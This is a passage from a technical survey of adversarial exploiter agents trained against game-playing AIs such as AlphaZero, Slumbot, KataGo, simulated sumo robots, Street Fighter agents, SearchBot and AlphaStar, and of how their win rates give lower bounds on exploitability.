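Timbers and colleagues got much better results with a curriculum. They first trained an exploiter against AlphaZero with one simulation per move, then continued training the same network against AlphaZero with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations.

This probably helped for two reasons. First, a new exploiter loses almost every game against a strong victim, so it learns little from the outcomes about which moves were better. It wins more often against a victim that barely searches, and what it learns can carry over because the victim's network is the same at every stage. Second, the exploiter's model of the victim is nearly correct at the start, since an agent with one simulation plays almost directly from its policy head. The model becomes less accurate only gradually as the victim searches more.

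The size of the improvement is less clear. Timbers and colleagues describe the results as "around 90%" without stating how many simulations the victim used. Wang and colleagues cite the same graph for win rates of 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent against AlphaZero with 800 simulations. The two accounts are consistent if the 90 percent comes from the beginning of the curriculum. A 90 percent win rate would give a lower bound of 0.80 on exploitability, while 65 percent gives 0.30. The lower figure is safer for the victim at full strength because it is the only one tied to 800 simulations in either paper.

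Even a 65 percent win rate changes the conclusion, because without the curriculum the same method won at most about 40 percent of games against victims with this much search, which gives no lower bound on exploitability above zero. The exploiters in the comparison of the two agents therefore probably stopped well short of a best response. The 20-point gap between them could reflect how hard each victim was to learn against from scratch rather than how much an ideal opponent would win. Some of the improvement could also come from longer training, if the curriculum's stages added up to more than the single run.

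The later attacks on KataGo also used a curriculum, with older versions of the victim's network as well as different amounts of search.

### Slumbot and the hand-tuned exploiter

Timbers and colleagues also used ISMCTS-BR against their reproduction of the poker program Slumbot, and it won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The exploiter could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all in during each of the four betting rounds. The reproduction would have lost only 750 thousandths per hand if it had folded every time.

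The local best response had won less than that from the original Slumbot, between 522 and 763, when Lisý and Bowling let it choose freely in all four rounds. But it won 4,020 (± 115, a 95 percent confidence interval) when they made it check or call through the first two rounds and then gave it the same four actions as ISMCTS-BR. With that one rule added by hand, a simple search produced a bound more than three times as high as the trained network's.

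The choice of actions cannot explain the gap, because ISMCTS-BR could also have checked or called for two rounds and then picked among the four actions. If the reproduction plays like the original, a best response limited to those actions would win around 4,000 or more, and the response ISMCTS-BR found won less than a third of that. But there is no result for the local best response with these four actions in all four rounds against Slumbot, so the two methods have not been tested against it under the same conditions.

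A victim that always calls shows why waiting helps. The best response is to check until all the cards are out and then go all in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. It goes all in on half of its hands and wins three quarters of those bets. With stacks of 200 big blinds, it earns $0.5 \times (0.75 - 0.25) \times 200 = 50$ big blinds per hand. The local best response goes all in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50 percent, even though later cards may reverse its lead. With the four actions available throughout, it won only 34 big blinds per hand. It won 49 when it had to wait until the last two rounds to bet, and the full 50 when it had to wait until the last. Against a victim that can fold, large early bets also make weak hands fold before they have put much money into the pot.

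Against the victim that always calls, ISMCTS-BR won 49.7 big blinds per hand without any rule about waiting. Against a victim that calls or raises with equal probability, it won 47.9, while the best setting of the local best response won 24.4. In limit hold'em against a victim that acts at random, ISMCTS-BR earned about 90 percent of what an exact best response would, compared with 65 percent for the local best response. The local best response did slightly better in limit hold'em only against the victim that always calls, which plays the rest of the hand exactly as the local best response assumes.

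These victims ignore their cards, so the exploiter has little to learn about what their actions mean. In small games, ISMCTS-BR also did well against victims that use their cards, usually earning at least 95 percent of the exact best-response value. Its result against Slumbot shows that this accuracy doesn't always carry over to a strong agent in a large game. A likely reason is that the local best response calculates its winning chances directly from the cards, while ISMCTS-BR has to learn them from the outcomes of hands. A single hand can swing by 200 big blinds, which makes an advantage of a few big blinds hard to detect.

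The local best response also required no training. Lisý and Bowling ran it on ordinary processors in batches of 1,000 hands. A batch took up to half an hour with only folding and calling, and generally up to eight hours with 56 bet sizes. Most of the computation goes to querying the victim, because evaluating each bet requires knowing what the victim would do with every possible hand.

The weakness of the hand-tuned search is that finding the best settings took an understanding of poker. Timbers and colleagues reasonably argue that ISMCTS-BR found substantial exploitability without such tuning, and that it can be used in games where nobody has a good rule to add. However, the hand-tuned search still provides the best available lower bound on Slumbot's exploitability.

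## Exploiters trained against the Go program KataGo

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available, with a method much like ISMCTS-BR. KataGo's strength is better established than that of the private AlphaZero agents. One of its networks, playing without search, ranked alongside top European players on the online server KGS. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with search, KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits per move and is more than 600 Elo points above the highest-rated human at 512 visits. They found two exploits, one of which still works when KataGo uses ten million visits per move.

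### Victim-play

Their training procedure, *victim-play*, is AlphaZero-style self-play with the frozen victim in place of one of the two players. It has four steps:

1. Start the exploiter's network with random weights. The network is small, and each evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's largest network in these experiments needs.
2. Play full games against a frozen version of KataGo, with the exploiter using 600 visits per move.
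3. Train the exploiter's network only on the positions where it was the exploiter's turn. Training on KataGo's turns as well would teach it to imitate KataGo.
4. Once the exploiter wins often enough, switch to a stronger version of KataGo and continue.

The adversary starts from a random network for two reasons. First, Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot read its weights, and so cannot copy them. Second, a copy of KataGo would already play good Go, and more training might only make it better at Go, whereas a random network is more likely to try the strange moves that expose a specific flaw.

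However, a random network loses almost every game. KataGo's training method helps a little because it also trains the network to predict things like which player will own each point on the board at the end of the game. The exploiter can learn from these predictions even in games it loses. Most of the help comes from the curriculum in step 4, which is possible because KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training.

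The first exploiter played six of these networks in turn, all without search. It started with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and moved to the next whenever its win rate passed 50 percent. The second exploiter started against a much weaker network and worked through eleven of them without search. It then played the last one with search, at 2 visits, 4 visits and so on up to 131,072, and had to win 75 percent of its games before each increase.

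An exploiter trained this way adapts to its current victim. As the second exploiter got better at beating the stronger networks, its win rate against the weakest one fell. A Go expert on the team studied the games and suggested that the weak network was saved by some of its many unnecessary defensive moves, which happened to block the traps, rather than by recognizing them.

### Predicting KataGo's replies

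The exploiter's search has to predict KataGo's moves, and Wang and colleagues compare three ways of doing this.

| How the search predicts a reply | Network evaluations per reply | How well it matches KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from KataGo's policy head | 1 | Closely without search, but underestimates KataGo with search |
| Average the policy head over rotated and reflected boards, then sample | Up to 8 | More closely without search, with the same problem with search |
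| Run KataGo's own search | One per KataGo visit | Exactly, apart from randomness, if the settings match |

The averaging in the second row copies KataGo, which averages its network's output over several rotations and reflections of the board when it plays without search. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, but it can slightly change the network's output.

Simulating the victim's full search, instead of sampling from its policy head, raised the first exploiter's win rate against KataGo with eight visits from 15 to 88 percent. The same network played in both cases, so the weakness was present in both, and the search that relied on sampling mostly failed to reach it. But the compute needed for full simulation grows in proportion to the victim's visits, which makes it impractical for training against a victim that searches heavily. Both exploiters trained with the method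 that needs the least compute.

Simulating only part of KataGo's search is a possible compromise. In 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, a version of the second exploiter that used the averaged policy head lost nine. In five of those losses, it made a mistake after reaching a winning position. The team went back to the last winning position in each of these five games and let the exploiter's search simulate some of KataGo's search. Ten simulated visits were enough to find a correct move in two of the five positions, 100 were enough in three, and 100,000 were enough in all five. With 100 simulated visits, the exploiter still does far less computation per move than KataGo. The possible gain is modest, since turning all five losses into wins would raise the win rate from 82 to 92 percent.

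### The pass exploit

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of it than their opponent. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game.

The first exploiter, called the *pass-adversary*, takes one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo. It also places a few easily captured stones in KataGo's area. KataGo is far ahead by a human count, so it passes without capturing them. The exploiter then passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer scoring rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The stray stones therefore keep most of KataGo's area from counting, while the exploiter scores its corner and wins.

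The exploiter's 99.9 percent win rate against KataGo without search took only 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. In every game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent after its last move. On average it predicted a win by about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by 86. The exploiter's own value head predicted the results almost perfectly, so a neural network can learn to judge these positions. KataGo's self-play training had probably included too few of them.

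The team also tested simple attacks written by hand, such as playing random moves near the edge of the board. The best of these won 45 percent of games when KataGo played Black without search, but none worked well once KataGo searched with four visits. They won mainly because of the 6.5 points that White receives for moving second. The trained exploiter won with both colors, often by more than 50 points.

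### The objection about scoring rules

Many Go players did not accept that the exploiter had won these games. In a discussion titled *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* on the forum LessWrong, several commenters objected that KataGo would have won under human scoring. Some argued that KataGo was right to pass, because its developers built it for human users who do not want to play on after the result is clear.

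A more specific version of the objection was that KataGo had trained under different rules. Its training rules do not require a player to capture dead stones inside *pass-alive* territory, which is surrounded by stones that the opponent could never capture, even with unlimited moves in a row. If KataGo's territory had been pass-alive, KataGo would have won under those rules.

Tony Wang, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied that the exploiter had trained under the same rules as KataGo. KataGo's area in the sample games was not pass-alive, so the exception did not apply and KataGo would have lost under its training rules as well. One critic checked the definition of pass-alive and withdrew the argument.

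A little search is usually enough for KataGo to find that passing loses and to play on, which also counts against the objection. If it were passing because it was following human scoring, more search would not stop it. Passing is therefore a mistake by KataGo's own evaluation. However, KataGo may not have had much training in avoiding this mistake. It trained under many rule sets, and its creator, David Wu, estimated that the one used here made up a few percent of the training data, or as much as 10 to 20 percent if versions that differ only in minor rules are included.

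A better criticism is that the exploit has little practical importance. The policy head is meant to suggest moves for the search, and people rarely run KataGo with so few visits. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu could not reproduce the losing passes when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play. The project's website, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, now says this exploiter can beat KataGo only up to about eight visits.

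### Patching the victim and training again

A win rate of 99.9 percent gives a lower bound of 0.998 on exploitability, out of a maximum of 1. Finding another weakness in the same victim could raise the bound by at most 0.002, however serious the weakness, because exploitability measures how well the best single strategy does against the victim, not the total effect of all the victim's weaknesses. An exploiter that already wins almost every game likewise gets almost no additional reward for finding a different way to win.

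The bound was already near its maximum only for KataGo without search. Training against more search could have pushed the exploiter toward a new strategy, but according to FAR AI, the team patched KataGo so that exploiters would not get stuck learning the pass exploit.

The patch is a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when it has no legal moves outside its own pass-alive territory. The first exploiter won no games against the patched version, which confirmed that it had been winning through KataGo's passes. Wang and colleagues then ran victim-play again with the patch on from the beginning.

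A patch can also introduce new weaknesses. The patched KataGo was slightly weaker than the original, winning about 46 percent of their games. It also mishandles *seki*, in which both players have stones in a shared area and whoever plays there first loses them. The right choice is often to pass, but the patch usually forbids that. An exploiter trained separately, starting from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up these positions. It consistently beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original, so the flaw came from the patch.

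The team therefore also had to test the new exploiter on the original KataGo. With KataGo at 4,096 visits, the main exploiter from the second round won 95.7 percent of games against the patched version and 97.3 percent against the original.

The method depends on someone understanding each exploit well enough to block it. This was easy for the passing exploit but has been much harder for the weakness found in the second round. Later attempts to train that weakness away have left KataGo open to new exploits, including one in which it gives away two stones for no good reason.

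### The cyclic exploit

The second exploiter, the *cyclic-adversary*, wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones. It first places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The exploiter slowly builds a second ring around the first, and KataGo often plays elsewhere instead of defending. When the exploiter fills the last empty point next to KataGo's ring, it captures the whole ring and takes a decisive lead.

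In one game the team analyzed, KataGo's value head estimated its chance of winning at more than 90 percent before move 10. The exploiter began to surround the ring at move 74, and KataGo could still have saved its stones just before move 189. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving moves.

Wu suggests that the ring shape causes the network's errors. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from all along it. In a ring, that information may travel all the way around and be counted twice, making the network overestimate the number of empty points next to the group. The team took positions with a ring and changed a stone or two to break it, leaving the score, the safety of the groups and the best moves almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently. These tests show that the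 ring matters, but not that double counting is the reason.

The exploiter won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched with ten million visits, the exploiter still won 72 percent of games, which gives a lower bound of 0.44 on KataGo's exploitability. Those games used 1,024 parallel search threads to keep the running time reasonable, and KataGo tends to play worse this way than with the same number of visits on a single thread.

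The cyclic exploit took about a hundred times more computation to find than the pass exploit. The table shows how the exploiter's results against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits improved with training.

| Training, in V100 GPU-days | Share of KataGo's training computation | Win rate | Lower bound on exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% | 0.29 |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94.0% | 0.88 |
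| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% | 0.91 |

The victim is the same in every row, so the rise in the bound comes entirely from the exploiter's training. After about 220 million training steps, the exploiter consistently beat KataGo without search, using a different trick that also targeted large groups. Its win rate at 4,096 visits was still close to zero, so the bound there would have been no better than zero. The exploiter had mostly switched to the cyclic exploit by 270 million steps, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million.

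More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten games that it had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the exploiter can respond by setting deeper traps. When KataGo had ten million visits, its last chance to escape came about eight moves before the capture on average, compared with six in games where it searched much less. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time with a billion visits, around a hundred times more than programs typically use in computer tournaments.

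### Losing to amateurs, and beating other programs

To check that the exploiters were not simply better at Go than KataGo, Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and those players beat the exploiter. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both exploiters. The cyclic exploiter also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

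These results may slightly understate how well the exploiters play against people, because their search used KataGo's moves to model human opponents. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have made much difference. An exploiter with a beginner's rank would have to improve greatly to change the conclusion.

When the cyclic exploiter played Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. Its low win rates in those games could mean either that the other programs were less vulnerable or that the search predicted their replies poorly.

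*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player and one of the paper's authors, learned the cyclic exploit by studying the exploiter's games and used it without a computer's help. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, a level at which even top professionals normally lose. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a customized version of KataGo, and beat it again after giving it nine extra stones at the start. His win over Leela Zero suggests that Leela Zero shares KataGo's weakness, and that the exploiter's 6.1 percent win rate against it understated how vulnerable it was.

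## Exploiters trained without search

The exploiters of KataGo planned each move by search, which requires a way to simulate both the game and the victim's replies. A *model-free* exploiter does not need to simulate either, because it takes each action directly from its network's output. It trains by playing complete games against the frozen victim, and a learning method adjusts the network based on the results. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) points out that any standard reinforcement learning method works, because playing against a fixed victim is a single-agent problem.

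### Setting up the learner

PPO is the most common choice. The main alternative is a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which learns to estimate how much reward will follow each legal action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to try alternatives. It also stores past moves in a *replay buffer* and trains on samples from it, so it can learn from the same game several times. A DQN must compare its estimates for every action, so it suits games with few actions. PPO can also handle continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a robot's joint.

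The exploiter's input must contain only what a player in its position would know. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) presents a training environment built from a simple fighting game. Each player sees where both fighters are, but not how long the opponent has been charging a special attack. Every action also takes effect eight frames (about 0.13 seconds) late. An exploiter that could react instantly would be playing a different game, so its winnings would not bound the victim's exploitability in the original one.

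The exploiter also needs some memory. A single screen image, for example, does not show which way a fighter is moving, so *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a platform for classic fighting games, gives the network several consecutive images at once. Holeček and Lisý encode everything a player has observed so far as a list of numbers (716 in Battleship). An exploiter with too little memory still gives a valid lower bound, but it may miss weaknesses that depend on earlier events.

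The simplest reward is the result of the game, but it arrives only at the end. Li and colleagues found that this was too little for their Street Fighter agents to learn from, so they also rewarded damage inflicted and penalized damage taken. They still scored exploiters by wins alone.

Researchers usually train a separate exploiter for each seat, since the two seats pose different problems. They stop training after a fixed number of steps or when the results level off.

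### When to do without search

A model-free exploiter only needs an opponent that responds to its moves, whereas search methods such as ISMCTS-BR have to restart the game from arbitrary positions and look up the victim's action probabilities. Gleave and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can observe the victim's actions but not its network weights.

Continuous actions also favor model-free learning. Ordinary tree search counts how often it has tried each action, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. *ApproxED* (2023) gives resource allocation and security games as examples of games with continuous actions.

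Model-free learning also removes the need to list every hidden state. When the exploiter plays real games against the victim, the hidden cards or ships behind each observation occur with the correct probabilities, so the exploiter learns an average over them without calculating any probabilities. But it cannot look ahead to check a line of play, so its network has to learn everything from the results of past games.

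### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots in four games. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, one robot takes a penalty kick and the other guards the goal. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoid robots and one between four-legged "ants".

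For each victim, they trained five PPO exploiters with different random seeds and kept the best one. Each exploiter trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was less than 3 percent of the victim's training. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

In You Shall Not Pass, the exploiter won 86 percent of games as the blocker, while the blocker that had trained alongside the victim won 47 percent. The exploiter lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

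The 86 percent win rate alone does not bound exploitability, because it covers only one seat and the value of the game is unknown. The original runner can fill the other seat. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the exploiter averages 0.72 as the blocker, and the original runner averages 0.06 against the original blocker. The mean of these two scores, 0.39, is a lower bound on the exploitability of the original runner and blocker as a pair.

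In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses, so the exploiter learned to kneel in the center of the ring instead of lying down. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the exploiters won 62 and 45 percent of games, fewer than ordinary self-play opponents did, so the self-play opponents were stronger evidence of those victims' weakness.

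To find out how the exploiter was winning, the team *masked* the victim's view of its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in the victim's input with a fixed, typical starting position. In You Shall Not Pass, the masked runner won 99 percent of games against the same exploiter, up from 14 percent with normal vision. Masking hurt the runner against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47 to 78 percent. The exploiter was therefore winning through what the runner saw rather than by getting in its way. Unusual behavior alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of games.

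Exploiters did much worse in ant sumo than in humanoid sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because an ant exploiter controls fewer of the victim's inputs (15 numbers for its joint positions, instead of 24). But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs. Exploits also exist in settings with few inputs. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a PPO exploiter learned to make a robot freeze by loitering near a corner. That robot was an easier target because it had trained only alongside a simulated person who acted at random.

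Training the runner against its exploiter reduced that exploiter's win rate from 87 percent to about 10 percent. A new exploiter then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first exploiter had beaten the original runner, this time by lying down and tripping it. The new exploiter also beat the original runner.

### The NashDreamer protocol

Holeček and Lisý published a more systematic procedure in September 2026. It has four steps:

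1. Save the victim at a chosen point in its training and freeze its strategy.
2. For each seat, train ten PPO exploiters with different random seeds, for 3,000 gradient steps each.
3. Run each exploiter against the victim for 100,000 games and record its average winnings.
4. Take the largest average for each seat and add the two together.

The sum is approximate NashConv, so half of it is a lower bound on exploitability. Keeping the largest of ten averages biases the estimate upward, but only slightly, because 100,000 games leave little random error in each average.

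They used this procedure to compare ways of training agents for two games too large for exact calculation. In Goofspiel, both players secretly bid a card for each prize and then learn only who won it. Their version has 13 cards per player. In Battleship, the players hide ships on 5x5 boards, then fire at each other's squares at the same time.

The victims were trained with two methods, magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and regularized Nash dynamics (RNaD). Both keep an agent's strategy close to a reference strategy to prevent self-play from cycling. NashDreamer adds a learned model of the game, so the agent can also practice in imagined games. The "replay" version of RNaD instead reuses stored games. Each entry in the table is the average approximate NashConv of ten victims, estimated with 200 exploiters. The ranges are two standard deviations across the ten victims.

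| Victim's training method | Goofspiel, 10,000 steps | Goofspiel, 30,000 steps | Battleship, 10,000 steps | Battleship, 30,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.827 ± 0.076 | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 1.306 ± 0.070 | 1.022 ± 0.150 |
| MMD with NashDreamer | 0.853 ± 0.074 | 0.763 ± 0.075 | 1.209 ± 0.126 | 0.817 ± 0.161 |
| RNaD | 0.742 ± 0.388 | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 1.416 ± 0.066 | 1.155 ± 0.183 |
| RNaD with replay | 0.756 ± 0.074 | 0.499 ± 0.074 | 1.438 ± 0.086 | 1.223 ± 0.120 |
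| RNaD with NashDreamer | 0.469 ± 0.138 | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 1.199 ± 0.131 | 1.169 ± 0.256 |

After 30,000 steps of Goofspiel training, exploiters won about half as much from RNaD with NashDreamer as from plain RNaD. Direct matches had shown no difference between agents trained with and without NashDreamer in this game. In Battleship, NashDreamer reduced the exploiters' final winnings against MMD but not against RNaD.

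These figures are comparable only with others obtained using the same exploiter budget, not with the exact NashConv values that the same paper gives for smaller games. An agent with a NashConv of 0.168 from a limited search could be more exploitable than one with an exact value of 0.3.

The exploiters train for 3,000 steps, a tenth of the victims' full training. Holeček and Lisý argue that this is enough because beating a fixed opponent is much easier than finding an equilibrium. That is reasonable in general, but it does not show that 3,000 steps are enough for these victims.

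Only one result failed their check against a copy of the victim, and they mark it with a dagger (†). It is the average over ten exploiters for RNaD with NashDreamer after 30,000 steps of Goofspiel. The average was only 0.093, and the exploiters fell short against two of the ten victims. This method also looks the least exploitable in Goofspiel, so some of its apparent strength may come from poor exploiters. The dagger marks only the clearest failures, since an exploiter that found a fifth of the available winnings could still pass the check.

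### Solly and Liar's Poker

In Liar's Poker, each player holds a hidden set of digits, and the players bid on how often a digit appears across all the hands. The last bidder wins one unit from every other player if the bid was correct, and otherwise pays each of them one unit. *Beyond Reasoning*, first released in November 2025, tested the agent Solly with DQN exploiters in a small version with three players and three digits each.

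The researchers trained one exploiter for each of the three seats, with copies of Solly in the other two. Each exploiter had a small network and trained for 1 million steps. Every 5,000 training steps, the researchers turned off the exploiter's random exploratory actions and evaluated it over 1,000 rounds. They averaged the last ten evaluations.

Exploiters won about 1.0 unit per round from the early version of Solly, which had trained for only 10,000 steps. Against later versions they won about 0.25 units per round, with little difference between the seats. An exploiter with four times as many units per layer did no better, so network size probably did not limit the winnings. That test does not rule out weaknesses in Solly that DQN has trouble finding at any network size.

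The three-player figure also has a narrower meaning than two-player exploitability, because it measures only what one player gains by exploiting two copies of Solly. It is not an upper bound on how much Solly could lose to two opponents who work together.

In the two-player version, Solly won 44 percent of 1,000 hands against its exploiter, so the exploiter earned about 0.12 units per hand, with a standard error of 0.03. Elite human players did not clearly expose this weakness. Solly won 48 percent of 100 hands against them, and 100 hands are too few to distinguish that result from an even match.

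### Fighting games

Li and colleagues trained Street Fighter agents with five two-player methods, including self-play and larger systems in which many agents train against each other. They then trained PPO exploiters against the highest-rated agent from each method until the results converged, using three seeds. The exploiters beat every agent, with average win rates between 88 and 100 percent. Ding's 2026 dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning*, reprints these 2024 results.

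A higher Elo rating gave almost no protection. The table compares three of the methods with a PPO agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent. Each pair of numbers gives the results for the left and right sides of the screen.

| Victim's training method | Elo rating, left / right | Exploiter's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO (two agents learn at once) | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
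| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| PPO against the built-in opponent only | not rated | 99% / 99% |

Li and colleagues conclude that two-player methods such as league training can make agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent does. The win rates fit that conclusion, but the differences are small and come from three seeds. It is clearer that all the agents were highly exploitable. People could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and well-timed low kicks.

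McDonald and colleagues (July 2026) trained five agents with each of four methods, then trained three PPO exploiters against each agent. Agents trained with EMAgnet, which keeps an agent's strategy close to a running average of its past versions, beat both kinds of PPO agent in direct matches. Exploiters also won the most from the EMAgnet agents, but the difference from the PPO agents was not statistically significant, so the experiment only suggests that the better players were more exploitable.

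The same game shows how a model-free exploiter can miss a strong move. One special attack requires the player to hold the attack button for 15 consecutive steps and then choose forward or back. Three of the six actions hold the button, so a player acting at random completes the sequence with probability $(1/2)^{15} \times 1/3$, or about 0.001 percent. The trained agents almost never used the attack. The exploiters used the same learning settings as one group of those agents, so they would probably also have missed an opponent's weakness to it.

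### Training against a copy of a slow victim

Some victims are too slow to train against, because model-free learning needs many games and a victim that searches may take minutes per move. Researchers can instead train the exploiter against a faster imitation of the victim, called a *proxy victim*.

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, did this for SearchBot, an agent for the seven-player board game Diplomacy. SearchBot starts from a *blueprint*, a network trained to imitate human players, and improves on it by searching for an approximate equilibrium each turn. Even at its fastest settings, SearchBot usually took at least a minute per turn. They therefore recorded games that SearchBot played against itself and trained a network, SearchBot-clone, to imitate its moves. SearchBot-clone needs only one pass through the network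 per turn.

Each exploiter had the same network design as its victim and started from the victim's weights. It then played one seat against six copies of the victim. Seven equal players would average 14.3 percent of the total score. The exploiters scored at least 54 percent against the blueprint and at least 42 percent against SearchBot-clone.

The second result shows that SearchBot-clone is highly exploitable, but it gives no lower bound on SearchBot's exploitability. A copy can have weaknesses that the original lacks. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent plays each move a third of the time, but its copy plays rock 40 percent of the time and the other moves 30 percent each. An exploiter that always plays paper earns an average of 0.10 per game against the copy and nothing against the original. If instead the original favored rock and the copy played evenly, an exploiter trained on the copy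 could find nothing to exploit.

A very accurate copy would allow a limited conclusion. Let $\pi$ be the original in a two-player game with payoffs between −1 and 1, let $\hat\pi$ be its copy, and let $\beta$ be the exploiter. Suppose the copy's action probabilities are so close to the original's that the two can be made to choose the same action with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ at every decision. Over $T$ decisions by the victim, the chance that the games diverge is then at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^T$. A diverging game can change the payoff by at most 2, so

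$$u(\beta,\pi) \ge u(\beta,\hat\pi) - 2\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 20 decisions, the correction is about 0.36, so winnings of 0.50 against the copy guarantee only 0.14 against the original. With 50 decisions, the same winnings guarantee nothing. The copy must also be this accurate in the positions that the exploiter creates, and a network trained to imitate SearchBot from its games against itself may be much less accurate there.

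Gray and colleagues describe the exploiter's score against the clone as a likely upper bound on what a similar exploiter would achieve against SearchBot. This is plausible because SearchBot plays better than its clone, but that does not prove the bound. The bound also covers only similar exploiters, not the best possible opponent.

The same paper also shows that an exploit can transfer poorly to other opponents. An agent called BRBot chooses the best action for the current turn, assuming everyone else follows the blueprint. It scored 69.3 percent against six copies of the blueprint but only 11.1 percent against six copies of SearchBot, which is less than an equal share.

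The remedy is to freeze the trained exploiter and play it against the original SearchBot. This takes far fewer games than training, and the BRBot matches show that games against six copies of SearchBot were feasible. Gray and colleagues report the exploiters' scores only against the blueprint and SearchBot-clone.

Two expert human players averaged 5.7 percent against SearchBot over 35 games. The same players had averaged 22.5 percent against the blueprint, which is good evidence that search made the agent harder for people to exploit. But neither the human players nor BRBot did better against SearchBot than a copy of SearchBot would have, so their scores give no lower bound above zero on its exploitability.

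## Exploiter agents in league training

Exploiters can also help train an agent. In *league training*, they search for weaknesses in an agent that is still learning, and the agent then trains against them. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes the best-known league, which produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's online ratings placed it above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

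### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft players build a base and an army, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. Strategies often beat each other in cycles, so an agent trained by plain self-play can keep switching between them without improving. *Fictitious self-play* avoids this by training against an equal mixture of all the agent's earlier versions, but it spends many games on opponents that the agent already beats almost every time.

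DeepMind trained twelve agents at once in its league for 44 days. They started from networks that imitated human players, because agents exploring at random would almost never discover a workable new strategy in a game with thousands of steps. From time to time, DeepMind froze a copy of each agent and added it to a shared pool of opponents, which grew to almost 900 players.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
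|---|---|---|---|
| Number (for the game's three races) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% the whole pool, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat | Current main agents, or earlier versions if they are losing too often | The whole pool |
| When a frozen copy joins the pool | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
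| Return to the human-imitating network | Never | After every copy | With 25% probability after each copy |

League training is meant to produce the main agents. A main exploiter has to beat the main agents, and a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no agent in the pool can counter. Neither has to play well against other opponents. Resetting the exploiters makes them start a new search instead of refining an old exploit. Nine of the twelve agents were exploiters, each with the same hardware as a main agent, so three quarters of the league's training hardware went to finding weaknesses.

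The league does not draw opponents from the pool equally. If $w_B$ is the learning agent's chance of beating opponent $B$, it meets $B$ with probability

$$\Pr(B) = \frac{f(w_B)}{\sum_C f(w_C)}.$$

The default weighting, $f(w) = (1-w)^p$, favors the opponents that beat the agent most often. The alternative, $f(w) = w(1-w)$, favors even matches, and the league uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling. Suppose an agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 percent of the time. With $p = 2$, the default weighting gives them 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games, while the alternative gives them 18, 50 and 32 percent.

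Vinyals and colleagues argue that the default rule matters most for learning from exploiters, because a successful exploiter may be only one of hundreds of players. An agent that trained against an equal mixture of those players could ignore the exploiter and barely lower its average result.

### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's composition in a smaller setting, with one map, one race playing against itself, and 10 billion training steps.

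| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

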